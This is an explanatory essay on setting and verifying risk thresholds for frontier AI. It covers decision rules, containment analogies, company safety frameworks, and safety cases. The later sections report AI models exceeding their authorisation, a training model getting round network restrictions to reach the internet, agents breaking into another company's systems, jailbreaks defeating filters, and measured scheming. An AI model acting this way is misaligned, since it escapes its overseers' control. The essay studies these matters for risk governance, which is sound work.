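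A related rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one in the same circumstances. Releasing to everyone could turn out as much as 1,000 points worse than the best choice, withholding 10 points worse, and vetted release only 8, so the rule favours vetted release. If someone adds a fourth column, in which thieves steal the model from a vetted customer and the loss is 300, the rule switches to withholding. Both rules depend heavily on which possibilities people think to list, and neither provides a test for when a possibility is too far-fetched to include.

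The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Applied to the developer, this would rule out lack of proof as an excuse for delaying safeguards, but it would not determine how many safeguards are enough. A strong form prohibits an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. Someone still has to decide what counts as safe, and a ban can have dangers of its own.

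*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a version of the principle from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned NASA of the danger without reliable statistics. It argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should demand before they take a warning seriously. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny.

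This reply works for AI development as a whole, if those claims deserve some credit. It works less well for a single release, where one expert may say 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. In that case, it is more useful to require that a warning come with a plausible mechanism, as the pencil example suggests. The biology developer's testers can describe such a mechanism step by step. That is enough to require a serious investigation and cheap safeguards, but probably not to justify a permanent ban by itself.

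### Options that are tolerable in many futures

Another approach is to look for an option that has tolerable results under a wide range of assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed one such method, robust decision making. Analysts test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find those in which it fails, and change the option or look for evidence about those combinations.

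The railway test of the biology example used five combinations of assumptions. In four of them, safeguards that block 99.9% of the dangerous assistance keep the added risk within one in a million a year. The added risk exceeds that limit only when attackers try once a year and the model raises the chance of successful production from 20% to 30%.

The most useful evidence for the developer would be a trial that can detect a rise from 20% to 30%, which takes only about 300 people per group. It doesn't need the much larger trial required to distinguish 20% from 21%. If the smaller trial showed that a rise to 30% was implausible, and the developer could also show that its safeguards block 99.9% of attempts, it could defend the release without knowing how often attackers try.

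The analyst chose the cases and nobody knows how likely each one is, so passing in four out of five does not mean an 80% chance of safety. The analyst could improve the score by adding harmless cases. The method also needs a definition of "tolerable", so it cannot replace a criterion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats how to handle uncertainty as one of the value judgements that go into setting a limit. The choice among these rules supports that view, because two people who agree on every fact about the biology model could still choose different rules and reach different decisions.

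### Limiting exposure instead of harm

When nobody can estimate the harm, it may still be possible to limit contact with whatever might cause it. Scientists who want to bring rocks back from Mars don't know whether Mars has life, or whether any life there could harm anything on Earth. The European Science Foundation nevertheless recommended in 2012 that the probability of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or more should be below one in a million. Earlier guidance had used 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest free-living bacteria, and the Foundation chose the smaller size to cover virus-like particles as well.

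The reasoning is simple. If harm can come only through a release, then

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm|release) ≤ P(release)

Engineers don't need to know any Martian biology to study whether a seal will leak or a capsule will break on landing. The limit also covers harms that nobody has imagined, as long as they depend on a particle getting out, which makes it the best rule in this section for dealing with undiscovered hazards.

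The limit remains a recommendation that no mission has yet had to meet. NASA and the European Space Agency planned a joint mission to collect samples, but in 2025 the White House proposed cancelling the American programme. China plans its own mission for around the end of the decade.

The limit still depends partly on judgements about harm. If a release were certain to kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean 8,000 expected deaths, and Kent would surely reject that limit. One in a million seems acceptable because most scientists think a Martian particle would very probably be harmless. The estimate of containment can also be wrong. In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, carrying solar wind particles, crashed in the Utah desert because its deceleration sensors had been installed backwards and its parachutes therefore never opened.

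Biologists took a less numerical approach at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. They had recently learned to move genes between species and did not know whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. Scientists had already paused some of the experiments, and at Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them, with containment matched to a rough judgement of the risk. They classed the risk as minimal, low, moderate or high, and required stronger physical barriers at the higher levels, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low air pressure. They also called for biological barriers, such as bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few kinds of experiment that seemed too risky for any containment then available, including work with genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

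Participants at Asilomar only had to agree on a rough ranking of risks, not on a probability. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. The approach suited accidents in a small number of laboratories, but the organisers left deliberate misuse largely off the agenda.

### What could contain a released model

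For the biology model, exposure would mean that someone who might misuse the dangerous ability gets access to it. The developer can try to prevent this by filtering the model's answers, limiting who may use it, and securing it against theft.

Filters on a public service are very weak containment by the standard of the Mars rule. If 1,000 people a year try to get past them and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that nobody succeeds that year is about 37%. Real filters may do worse, as Ziosi and colleagues report that one public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies.

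Restricting the model to vetted users helps more, because fewer people can try. Suppose the developer gives access to 50 laboratories, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of letting the wrong person in. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% a year. This is much better than the filters but still far above one in a million. The developer would also have to estimate how likely a leak is to end in an attack, and a limit on exposure was supposed to make that sort of estimate unnecessary. Only a model kept inside the company under very strong security might come close to the Mars standard, and some employees would still have access to it.

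Asilomar's graded approach seems more realistic. A developer could offer harmless abilities to everyone, reserve advanced biology for vetted laboratories, and delay releasing anything that no available containment seems strong enough to control. Gradual release could then provide evidence for relaxing the containment levels. These levels would also have to account for intelligent opponents, which Asilomar's mostly did not.

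If people can download the model, the developer permanently loses physical containment and can rely only on the equivalent of the weakened bacteria, a model that lacks the dangerous ability in the first place. Developers can try to build one by removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues describe emerging evidence that this filtering can robustly keep models from learning about complex scientific fields, but it works less well for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Techniques that suppress an ability after training are more fragile, because users can often restore it with further training. A developer that relies on either method should have testers try to restore the ability before release, with at least as much skill and computing power as it expects attackers to have.

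## Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk thresholds

Frontier AI developers mostly decide whether to release a model by looking at what it can do, and rarely by comparing its estimated risk with a limit. If the model stays below a capability threshold, they can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it reaches the threshold, they must add specified safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, accepts this as the best method for now but recommends that developers derive their capability thresholds from a stated limit on harm.

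### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

The proposal has four steps:

1. The developer sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people.
2. It builds a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to that harm.
3. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.
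4. It tests each new AI model for that ability and decides mainly on the result.

In the first step, the developer also has to decide which events the threshold covers, because a limit on a narrower set of events should be stricter. US regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. The time period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss an attacker who takes three years to build a weapon.

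Suppose the developer with the worrying biology results follows these steps, using the invented inputs from its risk estimate and a limit of one in a million a year. If attackers try once a year, each percentage point that the model adds to their chance of successful production adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If they try once a century, each point adds 1 in 200,000. Dividing the limit by these figures gives the largest rise the developer can allow:

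| Share of dangerous help that safeguards block | One attempt a year | One attempt a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 points | 0.2 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 20 points |
| 99.9% | 2 points | Any rise |

The capability threshold therefore depends on the same unknown number of attempts as the risk estimate did, and just as much on the risk limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Choosing the strictest limit instead of the loosest would make the capability threshold 100,000 times lower.

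The developer still benefits from having the argument earlier. Experts can debate the number of attackers months before a launch, when no finished model is waiting for release, and the release decision then depends on something testers can at least try to measure. Their measurements may be imprecise, since detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would require about 6,500 people in each group of a trial.

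Some laws use training compute, an even rougher proxy for risk than capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Regulators can check this figure early and cheaply, but compute is only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

### Arguments about using risk thresholds directly

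Most other industries compare estimated risk directly with a risk threshold, and Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so the developer does not spend effort on an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also provides a common unit for comparing hazards. A developer that sets a separate capability threshold for each hazard may unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyber attacks as from biological weapons, although risk estimates alone could reveal this. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to ignore a high risk estimate or to call it acceptable afterwards. A regulator that limits harm does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

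Their main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that risk estimates are still too unreliable, partly because nobody has all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

A strict limit also rewards developers for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the total. This should make deliberate manipulation harder, though assessors who all work for the developer could still share its optimism.

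Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee every use and are not responsible for every misuse. Koessler and colleagues take this as a reason to define which harms count. They think a threshold is easiest to justify where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. The feared biological attack fits this description well, unlike gradual job losses.

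People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already settle this question, without discussing it, every time they release a model.

One proposal is that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For instance, a company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could veto the release. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom. A company could learn that its capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. Almost every current estimate is open to serious doubt, so a company could nearly always find such a reason.

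### What five companies require before release

The main developers' safety frameworks differ on what makes a risk acceptable for release. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Framework | The risk is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge that the benefits justify it |
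| OpenAI | April 2025 | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | a company body finds the safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model has reached |
| Meta | 2025 | safeguards have reduced it to "moderate" levels |
| xAI | August 2025 | the model stays within limits on two tests of its behaviour |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its capability thresholds, which would probably cover the biology developer's model, is for AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small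 teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework for its legal duties, but it still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

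The April 2025 version replaced a simpler rule, under which OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). That rating already took safeguards into account, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But it still replaced a rating on a published scale with a phrase that OpenAI has not defined.

The frameworks do contain some numbers:

- OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it involves "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This measures severity.
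- xAI is concerned with attacks that cause "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", which also measures severity.
- Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5", or if AI is plausibly the main reason that progress has doubled in speed. If models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold increase in training resources would allow, doubled speed means an 81-fold increase. These figures measure ability and pace.
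- OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. This measures pace.
- xAI's August 2025 framework requires an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20" on restricted queries, and a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model knowingly makes false statements under pressure. These measure behaviour.

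None of these is a risk threshold, because none limits the probability of harm. A company could accept a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10 million chance of killing thousands of people and still use OpenAI's definition of severe harm. xAI's limits are at least easy to check, but they are loose. If each restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, someone who asked 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would also be within the limits.

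### The argument behind a capability threshold

A developer that uses a capability threshold to justify a release relies on roughly this argument:

1. The developer has a risk threshold that marks the most risk it should accept.
2. Its risk model correctly links the ability to the harm.
3. Its tests show how much of the ability the AI model has.
4. If the model has reached the capability threshold, the safeguards bring the residual risk below the risk threshold.
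5. So the risk from releasing the model is acceptable.

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI examined how well companies support such steps in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

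The scores have several limitations. SaferAI based its criteria on a framework that its own researchers had helped develop, and it had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy. It scored the documents rather than what companies do, so a careful company with a brief policy could score badly, and a company could get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its policy. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

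The first premise fails for every company in the assessment. Meta scored 22% on stating a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Companies did better on the criterion that accepts a description in words. Meta scored 75% on it because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it uses the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and it attaches no acceptance criteria to its levels for misaligned models. No company scored above 10% on combining severity with probability, and nearly all scored zero on consulting the public or outside experts about how much risk to accept.

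Companies have made more progress on the second premise, the link from capability to harm. Meta publishes threat scenarios, and xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. But no company in the assessment published probabilities for its scenarios. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could cause catastrophe and neglected how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood may make a threshold too lenient, but it may also make one too strict, for example when no plausible attacker could use the capability.

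The best companies score well on testing. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full ability, and gave Anthropic 100% for specifying how often it tests. But the tests have become harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024, it had also found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

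The fourth premise, about safeguards, has the weakest support. No company scored above 25% on proving that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient for its own thresholds. SaferAI also found no clear limit such as "attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time". xAI's limit on restricted queries comes close, but a policy would also have to specify how hard the testers try.

Even when these premises are weak, a capability threshold can usefully trigger a pause, a stricter test or a public warning. But it cannot show that a release is safe enough if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

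### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), contained something close to a risk acceptance criterion. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic never put a figure on those levels, but the promise meant it would have to stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards were not good enough.

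Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic explains in the current version that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence over safety. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

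The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer believes it is ahead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. An April revision clarified that Anthropic may pause in other cases, but the policy does not require it to.

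The change weakens the criterion mainly by loosening what Anthropic must do when it isn't met. The new wording, a judgement that benefits justify the risks, is no vaguer than "acceptable" was. But under the old policy, an unacceptable risk required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did, whereas its duty to delay now depends largely on what they do. In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risk that remains after safeguards, and it must acknowledge when that risk is high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

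GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously defends the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. GovAI adds that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because an honest policy is more useful from now on even if the broken promises give people less reason to rely on the next one.

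Anthropic could make this change without a model failing a test or an outside body agreeing. Under the procedure it had set out beforehand, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported difficulty ruling out that a model had reached the research threshold. That difficulty meant the old commitments were about to become harder to apply, though the timing does not show that it caused the rewrite.

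### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publicly defined its Critical capability threshold for cyber attacks in April 2025. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts.

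After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

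The safeguards are harder to judge. The framework described in some detail the security that a High model needs, but SaferAI found no similar detail for a Critical one. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for High models.

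OpenAI slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

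The threshold did lead OpenAI to take these expensive steps. But while OpenAI had published its standard for measuring Astra's ability 16 months earlier, it was still working out the standard for safeguards when it judged them. OpenAI designed the safeguards, set the standard for them and decided that they met it. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

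A later release shows that a model's capability level does not by itself determine who gets access. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical too. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI gave this model only to a small group of vetted customers. The two models reached very different groups of people despite having the same rating, because OpenAI's decision about access depended on the safeguards and on which requests each model would carry out.

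### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the plan in September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it exceeded its authority, and a capability threshold would not separate such a model from an equally capable one that does only what it is told. OpenAI's framework described how a model should behave to be safe despite possible misalignment, but SaferAI found that these descriptions were goals without measurable limits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority or what rate would have been acceptable.

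The company made this decision itself, as it had with Astra, and seems to have acted more cautiously than its published criteria clearly required. That is to its credit, but because those criteria set no limit, it could release a later model with similar results.

A similar problem arose on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration flaw to get round network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes a process that requires stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training and will slow OpenAI's releases. On 16 November, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*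 that METR and three other outside organisations had begun to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. A published limit on unauthorised behaviour would give these assessors a definite standard to check the models against.

### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a "low" risk rating. Version 3.4 of its policy, which was in force by then, does not define "low" or attach a probability to it.

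The policy requires Anthropic to consider each kind of threat, test the model's abilities and behaviour, assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. External review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions.

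Words like "low" and "moderate" can hide large disagreements. Suppose one reviewer thinks "low" means a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that the model causes a catastrophe with 10 million deaths, and another thinks it means 1 in a million. The first is accepting 10,000 expected deaths a year and the second 10, yet both could approve the same rating. Even a wide numerical range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million", would expose the difference.

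### What capability thresholds catch and miss

The best argument for capability thresholds is that testers can measure an ability before it has harmed anyone. Astra's rating let OpenAI warn the public 27 days before the release without estimating how many criminals would attack or how much damage they would do. A company that had to finish such an estimate first might have said nothing until much later.

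Capability thresholds should also be hard for a company to dismiss, though the record is mixed. A company that has promised to act when its model can do a certain task looks foolish if it denies that the task matters once the model succeeds. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some revisions are improvements, and Anthropic publishes its reasons, but a threshold restrains a company only if the company keeps it in place when a model gets close.

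Capability thresholds also don't account for changes outside the model. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, a model that was safe enough last year may become dangerous without gaining any new abilities. Better defences would make the same model less dangerous. Companies could adjust their thresholds for such changes, but SaferAI gave 10 of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring them. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

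Other harms do not grow with ability. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it a year, so it gives such advice 10,000 times a year. Its successor makes the mistake half as often but is so much more useful that people talk to it ten times as much, and the yearly total rises to 50,000. The new model is better at medicine, and no threshold for dangerous abilities would stop its release.

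Koessler and colleagues would keep risk thresholds as a direct check in case the capability thresholds turn out to be wrong or out of date. Medical advice would be a good place to start, because dangerous answers are common enough that a company could count them and compare the total with a limit every few months. For a mass-casualty attack, the check would depend on the same poor risk estimates that made capability thresholds attractive.

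## Showing that a criterion is met, before and after release

A developer that has set a limit on risk still needs evidence that its model meets that limit. The most direct evidence is a record of safe operation, but a very low limit requires an extremely long record.

### How much testing a low limit needs

The 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n accident-free years also applies to hours or any other independent trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that chance is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

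To support the claim that a machine fails at most once per 10 million hours, it would have to run for about 30 million hours without failing, which is roughly 3,400 years. A thousand machines running at the same time would take about three and a half years. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would require a hundred times as many hours.

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody could reach strong confidence in such a low rate before an aircraft entered service. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) summarise the argument in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, engineers could not convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, and could not feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a catastrophe. Western aviation regulators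 accept software without this kind of statistical demonstration if its developers followed recognised practices, which amounts to relying on a code of practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing, although it mostly applies this to systems with less extreme individual limits.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance, so the test looked impractical at the time. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's have since made such distances feasible, but only by driving on public roads before this evidence of their safety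 existed.

### When attackers choose the inputs

The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. An attacker looks for inputs that do not.

Suppose the developer with the worrying biology results picks 30,000 dangerous requests at random from a large collection, and its safeguards block them all. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. But if one phrasing in 100,000 gets through every time, the test had only about a 26% chance of finding it. An attacker who keeps trying variations may find it, use it for every later request and post it online. The failure rate among attackers could then rise from almost zero to almost 100% in a day, although nobody has changed the model.

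The developer can get a better estimate by counting attackers instead of requests. If 30 independent teams each attack the safeguards for a month and none gets through, the upper bound on the chance that a similar team succeeds is about 10%. This figure is more realistic but much less reassuring, because if 1,000 equally skilled teams attacked the released model, as many as 100 might succeed. The estimate still assumes that the hired teams are as skilled as the real attackers and that the real attackers do not share what they learn.

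### Safety cases

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets a very low risk limit, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a safety case. A safety case makes a main claim, such as that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and divides it into narrower claims that together are supposed to establish it. The narrower claims rest on evidence and assumptions.

If the biology developer wanted to offer its model to vetted laboratories, it might claim that very few dangerous people could get access, that safeguards would block most harmful help, and that monitoring would catch misuse early enough to stop it. It would support each claim with test results or records. A reviewer could then challenge any of this evidence, or ask whether the narrower claims would be enough even if all were true.

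In a safety case, a company argues that it has met a goal set by the regulator. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how other industries adopted them after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

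There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) say they believe safety researchers agree that safety cases are the best approach for AI, but concede that the empirical support is weak, partly because good experiments would be slow and expensive. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. An official review concluded that this had happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, after one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

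### Arguing two claims side by side

Many safety cases for AI use the word "sufficient" at every level. The system is sufficiently safe because the model is sufficiently accurate, and the model is sufficiently accurate because the training data are sufficiently good. Wolny and colleagues report that this is difficult because the claims depend on each other. Nobody can say how good the data must be without knowing how accurate the model must be, and a very good model might make up for worse data.

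In 2021 a group of German software engineers proposed a structure that avoids much of this by separating the claim that the system meets a numerical target, with a stated level of confidence, from the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP test).

Their example is a driverless vehicle that moves goods around a factory. It uses AI to detect whether a person is signalling for it to go first, and it might hit someone if the AI detects a signal the person never gave. The numerical claim is that it makes this mistake in no more than one of N cases. The engineers suggest that the chance of wrongly confirming this claim might have to be below 1 in 10,000, rather than the usual 5%. If N is 100,000, the developer would need about 920,000 representative cases without a mistake, compared with 300,000 at 5%.

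The ALARP claim and the claim that the model meets its target need different evidence. The developer's choices while training the model and looking for its weaknesses help support the ALARP claim. For instance, the developer can show that it kept searching for better settings until it stopped finding reasonable improvements. These choices don't show that the model meets the target, so the developer also has to test it on fresh data that represent actual use. If it uses the test results to improve the model, it needs new test data, because the model may now do better on the old data than it would in use.

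Each claim rules out systems that the other would allow. A system can be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous. The engineers mention a leading system for recognising traffic signs that might get 1 in 200 stop signs wrong, and a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. The numerical target would rule it out even if no better system existed. Under the ALARP claim, the developer must also fix a defect that costs little to fix, even if the model already meets its target.

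Using both a risk target and ALARP also helps when the evidence is poor. If nobody knows which training methods make a model safer, the ALARP claim is weak, but a good test can still detect an unsafe model. If the target is too low to verify by testing, the developer must still adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Those safeguards reduce the risk but don't show that it is acceptable.

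For the feared biological attack, both claims are weak. Nobody can test whether the risk is below 1 in 800,000 a year, and the benefit of an expensive safeguard depends on an unknown number of attackers. The developer could set a testable target for part of the problem, such as a maximum rate at which skilled testers get past its safeguards, but it would still have to argue that meeting this target keeps the overall risk low enough.

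### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since about 2024, researchers have been writing outline safety cases for frontier models, mostly arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its developer can control it, at release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this work from the standpoint of conventional safety engineering, mainly for starting too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests confirm those decisions. A frontier developer that trains a model first and then looks for problems relies mostly on not having found any.

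They also object to how some of the arguments are built. In one published outline, test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning explaining why those tests are enough. They find it odd that some researchers consider only catastrophes. A model that pursues the wrong goal is hazardous before it causes billions of dollars of damage, and smaller harms can give early warning of larger ones.

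The general point seems right. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, which is unconvincing if they leave out most of what those industries do. But the advice is difficult to follow in full, because AI developers make far fewer deliberate decisions about a model's behaviour than engine designers make about an engine. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is probably the nearest equivalent to a safe design, and few other training decisions are so clearly connected to a particular hazard.

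Feakins and colleagues sketch a case of their own with two hazardous events, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they describe controls during development, at release and afterwards. This is more thorough, but it still doesn't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reduced a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Whether the developer should accept it depends on what happens when the model still schemes, and on how many times it will do so once millions of people use it.

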